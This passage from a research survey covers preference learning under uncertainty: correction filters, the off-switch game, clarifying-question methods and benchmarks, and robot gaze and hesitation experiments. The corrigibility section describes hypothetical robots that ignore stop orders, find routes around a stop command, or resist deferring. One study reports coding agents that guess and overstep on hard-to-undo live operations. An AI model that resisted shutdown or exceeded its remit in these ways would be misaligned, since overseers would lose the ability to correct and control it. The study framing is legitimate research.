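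With a single feature, $\Sigma=H=N=1$ and no drift, the first correction moves the weight by half the difference in the feature and cuts the variance to 0.5. The second moves it by a third of the difference and cuts the variance to 0.33. If the laptop is so far from the arm's path that no small change in preference would alter the motion, $H$ is zero, and the robot learns nothing about the laptop from the correction. Allowing a drift of $M=0.1$ keeps the variance above about 0.27, no matter how many corrections the person makes. This would help the owner whose preference reversed when the cat moved in, because the robot would keep learning from new corrections.

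Once the owner has stopped giving corrections, the robot can use $\Sigma$ to plan cautiously. It takes its best estimate and, for each feature, adds two alternatives one standard deviation to either side. Then it picks the motion with the best worst case over this set $\Gamma$:

$$\xi=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\;\gamma^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$$

The coffee robot is sure about the laptop but unsure about the table, so at least one alternative makes crossing the table look bad, and the robot goes around it. While the owner is still correcting it, the robot should instead move close to the table, where a correction would teach it most, so Losey and O'Malley have it choose starting positions that bring it there. In their simulations, the filter learned faster than the fixed learning rate, even though the simulated users' corrections were biased in a way that violated its assumptions. Choosing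 the starting position helped most when the robot already knew one weight and was unsure of the other. They didn't test the method with people.

The worst-case rule works for laptops because being nowhere near one is a natural zero, but height has no natural zero. Suppose the dish robot's best estimate of the height weight is +0.2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the alternatives are +1.2 and −0.8. The estimate implies that the owner slightly prefers high plates, but the worst-case rule keeps them as low as possible, since a height of zero scores zero under every alternative. If the designer had instead measured distance down from the top of the arm's reach, the same rule and evidence would put the plates at the top.

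A second weakness is that the new $\Sigma$ does not depend on what the owner's correction was. A correction that contradicts everything learned so far therefore leaves the robot with the same uncertainty as one that confirms it all. Losey and O'Malley use this independence to calculate the new $\Sigma$ in advance.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can wait for a person's approval before acting. The robot does not know $U$, the value of its proposed action to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

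A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, while the best the robot can do alone is to act if $U$ is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)\;\ge\;0$$

The value of deferring to the person can't be negative, because the person stops the action if it is bad and allows it if it is good. The value is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is trying to serve the person but is unsure what the person wants therefore has its own reason to leave the off switch working.

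If a load left on the counter is worth 0, the dish robot can expect $10p$ from announcing its likelier height and waiting, where $p$ is its probability that this height is right. Acting is worth $20p-10$, so waiting gains $10(1-p)$. That is 5 when the robot is 50% sure, 0.5 at 95%, 0.1 at 99% and nothing when it is certain. The result also assumes that asking for approval places no burden on the owner. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that this condition is necessary. If each request burdens the owner by 1, the dish robot should stop waiting once it is 90% sure.

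People also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the planned height is right or wrong. The gain from waiting falls to

$$\Delta=10\,(1-p-\varepsilon)$$

With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot should defer exactly as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot is 95% sure and the owner errs 10% of the time, it does better to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

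$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{person overrules the robot})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how steeply it rises with $U$. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike. The first term is what it gains because the person's decisions carry information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

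Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't fix a weak incentive by making the robot as unsure as possible.

Some apparent human errors come from the way the robot asks. A person who has to choose between options they cannot rank may choose differently each time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the robot will then treat the person as irrational. The robot could therefore defer less to an owner who is never allowed to answer "I can't compare these".

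### When the owner knows less than the robot

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has obtained code for deleting files that works with only one version of the user's operating system, either 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows which version the code works with, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

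| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0, the average payoff rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't wait.

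The user cannot see what they are approving. If the assistant could tell them which code it had, they would approve the two matching combinations, for an average of 2, and always waiting would again be optimal. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication does not always help, and in some of their examples it makes the assistant defer less.

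### A confident robot with a wrong model

*The Veto Variable* (2026) states that the off-switch result holds only if the robot's uncertainty is calibrated, the person's interventions are informative, and the robot has no other way of getting the same information. The main objections concern robots for which one of these conditions fails.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot compute +54 instead of −50. A robot with this error is still unsure which kind of person it serves, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it ignores any order to stop. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the robot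 can gain at best.

If the designer instead builds in a stop command that the robot cannot overrule, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys, which raises the average value to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the stop command doesn't work, it takes it.

A subtler objection applies to a robot that can learn in other ways. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that such a robot may resist being stopped because it expects to do better by studying people until it has nothing left to learn and then acting on the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this limitation of their model. The Arbital entry adds that an AI may also choose a compromise instead of deferring. If it is unsure whether people want paperclips or staples, it might calculate that making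 half of each is better than anything people would do if it let them decide.

How much this matters depends on what the system ends up believing. If the dish robot has correctly learned that its owner wants low plates, it can stop waiting for approval without causing harm. Arbital accepts that a system which reliably learned the right preferences wouldn't need to defer, but adds that, as of 2017, nobody had a credible proposal for building one. So the disagreement is largely about whether designers can write down a set of possible preferences that includes the true ones.

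These models can fail in several ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating biased people as noisily rational can leave a robot worse off than if it had learned nothing from them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that these systems represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one. Carey also argued that reasoning over every possible preference is intractable, but this has become less of an obstacle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that assists players in Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Even a set that large may not include what a particular person wants.

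In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) look for ways to make such errors less dangerous. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still learned the right weights. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

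They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the model would have led it to the same action. If the model often fails this easy test, it probably lacks a feature, and the robot goes on obeying after the trial. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results. Carey replies that the test misses some faults. For example, a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will record both as the same action, predict the person's orders perfectly, and then keep choosing the bad one.

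Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts safety in separate objectives that take absolute priority over the task, and Benavoli and colleagues give the same priority to an instruction to shut down. No gain on the task can outweigh a stop command, however sure the system is. This seems the better protection against a system that is confidently wrong, provided the priority is implemented correctly, but it doesn't help the system find out what the person wanted instead.

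### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot that lacks a feature might still detect that it can't explain the owner's corrections. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with $\beta$, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational model. Their robot infers $\beta$ along with the weights, whereas most methods fix it in advance.

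If some set of weights $\theta$ explains a demonstration well, the robot infers those weights and a high $\beta$. If every set explains it badly, the person's behavior looks almost random under all of them, and the most likely $\beta$ is low for each one. The robot raises a flag when the most likely $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$ it considers. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and continue.

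Corrections have to work in near real time, so for these the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push $u_H$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is height. A push of 1 unit down and 0.5 sideways gives a $\hat\beta$ 16 times as high as a push of 1 down and 2 sideways, because the second push has more sideways movement, which doesn't affect height. The robot then scales how much it learns from the correction by the probability that the correction was about a feature it knows.

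Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Compared with a robot that learned from every push, the method lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported fewer signs of unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, but they did not feel that the robot understood the task any better. That view was reasonable, because the robot had avoided learning something false but had not learned what they wanted.

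The method fails when a feature the robot already has happens to fit the person's motions. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, some of their motions also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. A robot with more features will make such accidental matches more often, and only more varied input can rule them out. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy person. If the owner shoves the arm down and accidentally knocks it sideways, $\hat\beta$ is also low, even though the robot has a feature for height.

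### What an onlooker can infer

A hedged action limits the damage from the robot's uncertainty, but it may not show that uncertainty to anyone. Suppose the owner sees the robot carry the plates at the middle height. The robot may be undecided between low and high, or it may be sure that the owner wants the middle. If asking is too burdensome, the robot moves in exactly the same way in either case. An owner who thought the two explanations equally likely will still think so after watching a hundred loads.

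An owner who knows how the robot makes decisions can do worse. If the penalty for asking is 1, an undecided robot would ask, so this owner will take silence as a sign that the robot is sure. That is a mistake if the robot has no way of asking, or if its designer set a higher penalty for interruptions than the owner would.

Other cautious actions are just as hard to interpret. The risk-averse coffee robot goes around the table because it is unsure about the table, but a robot that had wrongly concluded that the owner dislikes it would take the same route. In the off-switch game, when the person is rational and asking for approval has no drawback, the robot waits for approval whether it is 51% or 99% sure of its plan. It tells the person what it plans to do, but not which part of the plan it is unsure about. A robot that ignores a correction because it can't make sense of it will look much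 like one that is stubborn or broken.

Hedging also gives the owner less reason to intervene. An owner who wants low plates gains 20 per load by correcting a robot that carries them high, but only 6 by correcting one that carries them at the middle height. If pushing the arm takes effort worth 8 and the owner considers only the current load, they will correct the robot that carries plates high and put up with the one that carries them at the middle height. If that robot treats not being pushed as approval, it will grow more confident in the middle height even though the owner wants low plates.

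The robot could try to show its doubt by slowing down or hesitating, but experiments are needed to find out how people interpret such movements. A short message that the height is undecided would be less ambiguous. An owner who wants low plates would learn from it that one push could be worth an extra 6 on every later load, and an owner who doesn't care could ignore the message.

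## Tests of question-asking language models on simulated users

Unlike the dish robot, a chat assistant that recommends films can't list every possible user, because a few weights can't describe someone's taste in films. But a language model can describe several people who might have made the request. One might love tense thrillers and avoid subtitles, and another might prefer slow foreign dramas. The assistant has nothing to ask if the same films suit all of them, but otherwise it should ask about how they differ.

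This also works for ambiguous instructions. If a user wants a list of customers sorted by name, a model can sort it once by first name and once by surname, and ask which the user meant only if the two lists differ. In both cases, the system treats disagreement among its samples as its uncertainty about what the user wants. Most tests of such systems replace the user with a second language model or a script that is given the hidden preference.

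### How BED-LLM picks a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, turn this idea into a procedure that works with an existing language model and needs no extra training. For film preferences, it has five steps:

1. The model writes a varied batch of user profiles, aiming for at least five. Each is a paragraph about one person's taste.
2. It checks every profile against the answers so far. If a person with that profile would have given one of those answers less than 20% of the time, it drops the profile. The remaining profiles count equally.
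3. It writes eight candidate questions, each with four possible answers and "none of the above".
4. For each question, it estimates how likely a person with each profile would be to give each answer, and calculates the information gain.
5. It asks the question with the highest gain, then starts again with the new answer.

Suppose the model has four profiles, and the question is whether the user likes subtitled films. Two of the profiles imply a 90% chance of "yes" and the other two a 10% chance. Averaged over the profiles, both answers are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Within any one profile, 0.47 bits remain, so the question's information gain is 0.53 bits. Choudhury and colleagues contrast useful questions with one about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict even if you know someone's taste in films. Its information gain is therefore zero, but a method that chose questions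 only for their unpredictable answers could waste a question on it.

If the user answers "yes" to subtitles, step 2 removes the two profiles that gave this answer a 10% chance. An exact calculation would keep them, with a combined probability of 10%. If the user picked the wrong answer by accident, BED-LLM therefore requires every later profile to fit the mistake.

The filter is still useful because language models are poor at keeping their guesses consistent with a conversation. In a game of 20 Questions, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates after the answers had established that the hidden person was male. The guesses are also repetitive. Rainforth's (2026) talk on the method, *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, shows 200 guesses at a person known for contributions to the arts, of which 93 were Vincent van Gogh. If a model's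 user profiles are this similar, they can all miss the same thing, as reward models can.

GPT-4o identified 93% of hidden animals in 20 Questions with the full method, compared with 45% when told only to ask informative questions. Without the filter, it identified 25%. When it chose among the same candidate questions by its own judgment, it identified 70%. Because of the calculation, Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours for 100 animals, compared with 26 minutes with simple prompting.

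### The film test

For the film test, Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write a profile of each of 200 real users from the MovieLens dataset, based on the user's ratings. A second language model received the profile and answered questions as that person. The questioner never saw the profile and could ask five questions. After each answer it recommended ten films, and the answering model rated them from 1 to 5 by how well they fitted the profile.

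The two main baselines were simple prompting and a version of BED-LLM that picked the question with the least predictable answer. BED-LLM's recommendations were rated highest with every model tested, and its lead appeared by the third question. The second baseline did about as well on average as simple prompting, which supports the point about ice cream. The differences were smaller than in 20 Questions. Rainforth plots the ratings for two pairs of models on an axis from 3.2 to 4.8, so even the films recommended before the first question scored above the middle of the scale. This left limited room for improvement.

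In some runs, the questioner and the answerer were copies of the same model, which makes the answers easier to predict than a real person's. BED-LLM kept its advantage when the two models were different. But in every run the answering model also graded the films, using o3's description rather than the original viewer's ratings. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the benefit for current models could be smaller or larger.

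BED-LLM's profiles are in plain language. Rainforth shows one that describes a viewer who likes memorable villains and is "not fond of subtitles". A user who read this profile could correct it directly, but in the test the user saw only the questions.

### Training a model to restore a profile

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask good questions, so that it doesn't have to calculate information gain during the conversation. They start with a complete profile of a film viewer and remove it piece by piece.

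In the paper's example, the viewer likes action and comedy, silly humour and the director Steven Spielberg, and has limited interest in animated musicals. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorts these facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The program then deletes the most specific fact, the one about musicals, and stores the remaining profile with the question about musicals. Next it deletes the fact about directors and stores what is left with the question about directors. It continues until it has deleted the genres and the profile is empty.

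A smaller model, Gemma 7B, trains on the stored pairs, learning to produce the question that would restore the fact missing from each incomplete profile. Because the program deleted the specific facts first, the trained model starts with broad questions about genre and period, then moves on to directors and humour.

In the test, the trained model began with an empty profile and could ask up to ten questions. A simulated user looked up each answer in the true profile, or said it had no preference if the profile didn't mention the subject. Montazeralghaem and colleagues then compared the rebuilt profile with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

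These scores measure how much of the profile the model recovered, but not whether the recovered parts mattered. A minor dislike of musicals can add as much to the score as a favourite genre. The scores also depend on the simulated user. When Montazeralghaem and colleagues replaced an untrained simulated user with one trained to find answers in profiles, the same questioner scored higher. The untrained user had therefore missed some answers that were in the profiles, which lowered the questioner's scores.

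Unlike BED-LLM, the trained model has no explicit probability distribution over the user's preferences. It learns which question usually comes next when certain information is missing from a user's profile. This takes much less computation, but it leaves the system with no measure of its uncertainty to show the user or to weigh against the burden of another question.

### When to ask and when to proceed

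Film recommenders in these tests ask a question every turn, but an agent that writes software or handles office work also has to decide whether to ask at all. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete tasks by deleting goals, constraints, data sources or background knowledge from complete ones, then ran agents on them to see whether each gap mattered. Some gaps caused failure, some led to a valid result that the user hadn't wanted, and some made no difference. An agent should ask only about the first two kinds.

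Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Human annotators gave each task three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. A query might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question addressed one of the gaps, the colleague gave the stored answer. Otherwise, the colleague replied that the question was irrelevant.

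The table gives the results for database queries. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
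| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On software changes, every model solved at least 67% of the tasks with full information, but none solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. The low solve rates understate how well the models asked, because a model had to fill every gap to solve a task. If a model has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps a model asked about is therefore a fairer measure of its asking than the share of tasks it solved.

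Most of the gaps also couldn't be found from the task description alone. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it couldn't. An assistant that asks all its questions before starting work will therefore miss much of what it needs to know.

Newer models do well when they are instructed to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, then one copy of it built the software while another took a test on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the test and delivered fully working software for 67% of the jobs, the best result of nine models. Models with higher test scores delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89), though this could partly be because stronger models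 are better at both.

The *SWE-Clar* agents had explicit instructions to clarify, so their scores measure how well they ask and understand, not whether they would have noticed the need to ask. All *HiL-Bench* tasks have gaps, so the benchmark can penalise irrelevant questions but can't show whether a model would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worth asking and tests them on both vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in accuracy, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgment.

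The right time to ask depends on what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the *LHAW* tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table covers two of the study's three sets of tasks and shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

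| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none. That fits the results for data-source tasks in MCP-Atlas, but in SWE-Bench Pro even very late information helped, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each row, so the exact percentages matter less than the early drop for goals in MCP-Atlas.

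When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions during simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked questions waited until about halfway through, on average, to ask their first, which is late for a question about the goal. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), so asking more did not guarantee better results.

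An agent should also be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests whether agents do this on 69 tasks in running and maintaining software systems, where a vague instruction might leave open which server to change. Five combinations of agent and model tended to guess when the target was unclear, and they were barely more cautious when a wrong guess could do more damage. They overstepped most often on live operations that were hardest to undo.

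### What simulated users leave out

With a simulated user, the experimenter knows the hidden preference and can check exactly whether a question revealed it. The experimenter can also repeat the same conversation with different questions, or run thousands of conversations, which would be too many for human volunteers. If a system can't recover a preference from a simulated user who answers every question truthfully, it probably won't recover one from a busy person.

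Success in these tests is weaker evidence of how a model would do with real users, because many simulated users are unusually helpful. In *ClarEval* (2026), a script answers questions about ambiguous coding tasks from a lookup table. In *SWE-Clar*, a supervising model checks each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. Real clients misremember things, contradict themselves and sometimes haven't decided what they want.

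Designers can make simulated users less cooperative. *UserSWE* (2026) includes users who describe a problem vaguely or suggest a plausible but mistaken cause. Records of real sessions determine how common each type is, but the designers decided how each type behaves. One type drops its mistaken idea as soon as the agent gives a reasoned objection. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) goes further and bases its simulated users on recorded sessions, copying the writing style of the people in them. But before a simulated user replies, it receives a list of the requirements the agent hasn't met and why each is unmet. A real person would have to examine the work to find those faults.

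These tests measure how well the system's questions target what it doesn't know, but not how well a person's corrections do. A simulated user that looks up answers in a profile has no beliefs about what the system has learned, so the system's questions can't make such beliefs more or less accurate. Habibian and colleagues gave their simulated users these beliefs, but they had to assume how people interpret questions.

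Tiredness and over-reliance raise the same problem. A designer could make a simulated user answer carelessly after the fifth question, or check the finished work less closely because the questions seemed sensible. But the designer would be choosing the size of each effect, which can only be measured in experiments with people.

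## Experiments with robots that show uncertainty by gaze, movement and touch

People may overlook a robot's glance or mistake its hesitation for a fault. Most experiments on these signals are small and date from before 2025. In some, researchers measured what people taught a robot. In others, onlookers only judged how confident the robot seemed.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) had people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in an online game. Players could reward or punish Sophie's last action, and click on an object to guide the next action towards it. Thomaz added the guidance clicks after an earlier test with 18 players. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, those players had used rewards to encourage future actions as well as to judge past ones.

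Sophie estimated the value of each action from the rewards. In the version with gaze, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose value was close to the best. Sophie therefore glanced once before acting if one action stood out, but looked around for four seconds if four were about equally good. In the version without gaze, Sophie waited for the same length of time before every action.

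Thomaz reports that, with gaze, the share of players' guidance given when Sophie was highly uncertain rose from 36% to 48%, and the share given when uncertainty was low fell from 85% to 79%. These percentages don't measure how often players helped when Sophie was uncertain. If five of a player's ten guidance clicks came when Sophie was highly uncertain, the player scored 50%, whether there had been five such moments or a hundred. The share could therefore rise simply because Sophie was uncertain more often.

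The two shares add up to more than 100% because both categories include moments when Sophie was considering exactly three actions. Subtraction removes the overlap:

| Actions Sophie was considering | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Guidance shifted towards the moments when Sophie had more options open, but the statistical evidence for this is modest. Thomaz's two tests split the same clicks at neighbouring points, so they largely measure the same thing. They were also one-tailed, which means they considered only a change in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the reported p-values of 0.015 and 0.027 to about 0.03 and 0.055, which would put the result for high uncertainty just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

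The pause is a bigger problem because, with gaze, players had four seconds to click when four actions were open and one second when only one was. Someone who clicked at random moments and never looked at Sophie would also have given more guidance under high uncertainty. Thomaz treats the delay as part of the signal, because it both prompts guidance and leaves time for it. A designer who only wants help at the right moments may not care whether the gaze or the pause brought it. But testing whether players understood the gaze would have required a Sophie that paused just as long while staring straight ahead. The comparison also covered only the timing of the guidance, not whether Sophie learned to bake faster.

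### Noticing that something has gone wrong

Thomaz's thesis also describes an experiment with Leonardo, a physical robot with a highly mobile face and ears. Participants taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of the participants, the robot looked at the button it identified as the one they were pointing at, and shrugged when it couldn't interpret a command. For the other half, it moved only to carry out the task or to answer a direct question. Thomaz analysed 18 of the 21 sessions.

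The task took 105 seconds on average with the signals and 176 seconds without them, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.082). The difference came from sessions with at least two errors, which averaged 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without. Sessions with one error or none were slightly faster without the signals, averaging 82 seconds compared with 90. Each subgroup contains only a handful of people, and the signals may have affected which sessions fell into each one, because they also helped people avoid errors.

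In the video recordings, someone about to name the blue button would notice that Leonardo was still looking at the red one and quickly name the red one instead. Without the signals, people had to check what the robot had learned by asking it to point to a button, which they did 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times with the signals. However, Leonardo's errors came from misheard speech and missed gestures, so the experiment is about misunderstandings in general rather than misunderstood preferences in particular.

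A much vaguer signal can be enough if there is only one thing to fix. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) used a small robot called Junior, which learned what happened when it poked or grasped objects. If an object was too far away or too close, Junior looked up at the person. Nobody could say afterwards exactly what the look had meant, but people responded by moving the object, which solved the problem. In the group that didn't see the look, two people had to ask the experimenter what was happening.

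The timing results are less convincing. People took 11.7 seconds to recover from an error with the look and 13.6 seconds without it, but the difference was not significant. When one unusual participant was left out, the time with the look fell to 5.9 seconds and the difference became significant. The reported statistics imply that this participant accounted for 23 of the 97 errors. The dish robot's owner would also be worse off than Junior's teachers, because a look that means "help" does not show them whether the trouble is the stacking or the height.

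### Teachers who see the robot's guess

Huang and colleagues tested whether people teach differently when they can see what a learner expects. Their 87 online participants sorted objects that lay in two rings around three bins. Objects from the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those from the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to teach both rules to an animated learner with as few examples as possible. When they picked up an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go, faster the surer it was. The object then went into the correct bin.

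Each participant taught one of three kinds of learner, once without seeing its guesses and once with them.

| Learner | Effect of the guesses on teaching | Effect on the teacher's picture of the learner | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with no favourite rule | No clear change | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Started out expecting every object in the nearest bin | More outer-ring examples | No significant change | Better |
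| Could not represent shape | More outer-ring examples, and more examples in total | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | Worse |

The last two rows matter most for correction. In both, teachers saw the learner getting the outer ring wrong and gave it more outer-ring examples. These examples were well targeted and helped the learner that could represent shape, but they made the other learner worse. Huang and colleagues' simulations with ideal teachers had predicted no gain for the learner without shape, but not a loss. The loss probably occurred because this learner has to explain the outer-ring examples by some other feature, which then interferes with what it has learned about the inner ring. Real teachers also took longer to accept that the rule was impossible to teach. Seeing the learner's guesses eventually helped them realize this, but only after their examples had done some damage.

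Everyone first taught without seeing the guesses. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the guesses could use what they had learned about the learner when teaching without them. However, people may teach better on their second attempt simply because they have had practice. Participants did a practice task and a quiz beforehand to reduce this effect. Practice can't easily explain why learning improved with one learner, stayed the same with another and got worse with the third.

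Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a PR2, a robot about the size of a person, which turned its head towards the bin where it predicted the object would go. At first it wrongly predicted that every object would go in the nearest bin. No one explained the gaze to the 17 students who taught the robot. Nine worked out that it showed the robot's prediction. The other eight thought the robot was checking where the object had come from, or nodding.

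The nine participants who understood gave more outer-ring examples when they could see the gaze, and the robot learned better. The eight who misunderstood did not change their teaching, and their robot learned no better. They still said the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop, so the gaze would have seemed to work for them too if the study had relied on questionnaires.

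Participants sorted themselves into the two groups, which weakens the comparison. The nine may have been more attentive people who would have improved on a second attempt anyway. Still, a designer can easily avoid the misunderstanding by telling people what the gaze means, which Huang and colleagues suggest testing.

### Slow and hesitant movement

Gaze needs a head or something like one. A plain robot arm can show doubt by slowing down or waiting. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built this into an arm that moved puzzle pieces on spoken instructions. The arm often couldn't tell which piece the speaker meant, partly because its camera confused green with blue. It moved in proportion to its confidence and waited above a piece for

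$$t=3\,(1-E)\ \text{seconds}$$

where $E$ is the strength of its evidence about what the speaker wanted, from 0 to 1. With evidence of 0.9 it waited 0.3 seconds, and with evidence of 0.2 it waited 2.4 seconds. A second version moved at constant speed and always waited 1.5 seconds. Both versions changed course if the speaker objected.

Eleven people watched videos of both versions and rated the robot's confidence after each piece. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the robot's internal confidence when speed and waiting varied, and at 0.40 when they didn't. So people could perceive how unsure the robot was, not just that it was unsure. The analysis treated the 88 ratings as independent even though they came from only 11 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

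Hough and Schlangen's viewers did much better than the PR2's teachers, almost none of whom noticed that the speed of its head movements varied. This may be because the viewers had nothing else to do and knew they would have to rate the robot's confidence. It may also have helped that they saw a whole arm slow down and wait, which is easier to notice than a slightly slower head turn. A person busy teaching probably notices less than these viewers did.

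People can also read slowness as a sign of something other than doubt. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018; presented in 2017), 40 online participants compared four versions of a robot arm handing over a cup. The arm moved fast or slowly, and it either paused on the way or didn't. Both slowness and pausing made the robot seem less confident, but pausing had the larger effect. Slowness, but not pausing, also made the cup seem heavier. An owner who sees the dish robot slow down may therefore conclude that the plates are heavy.

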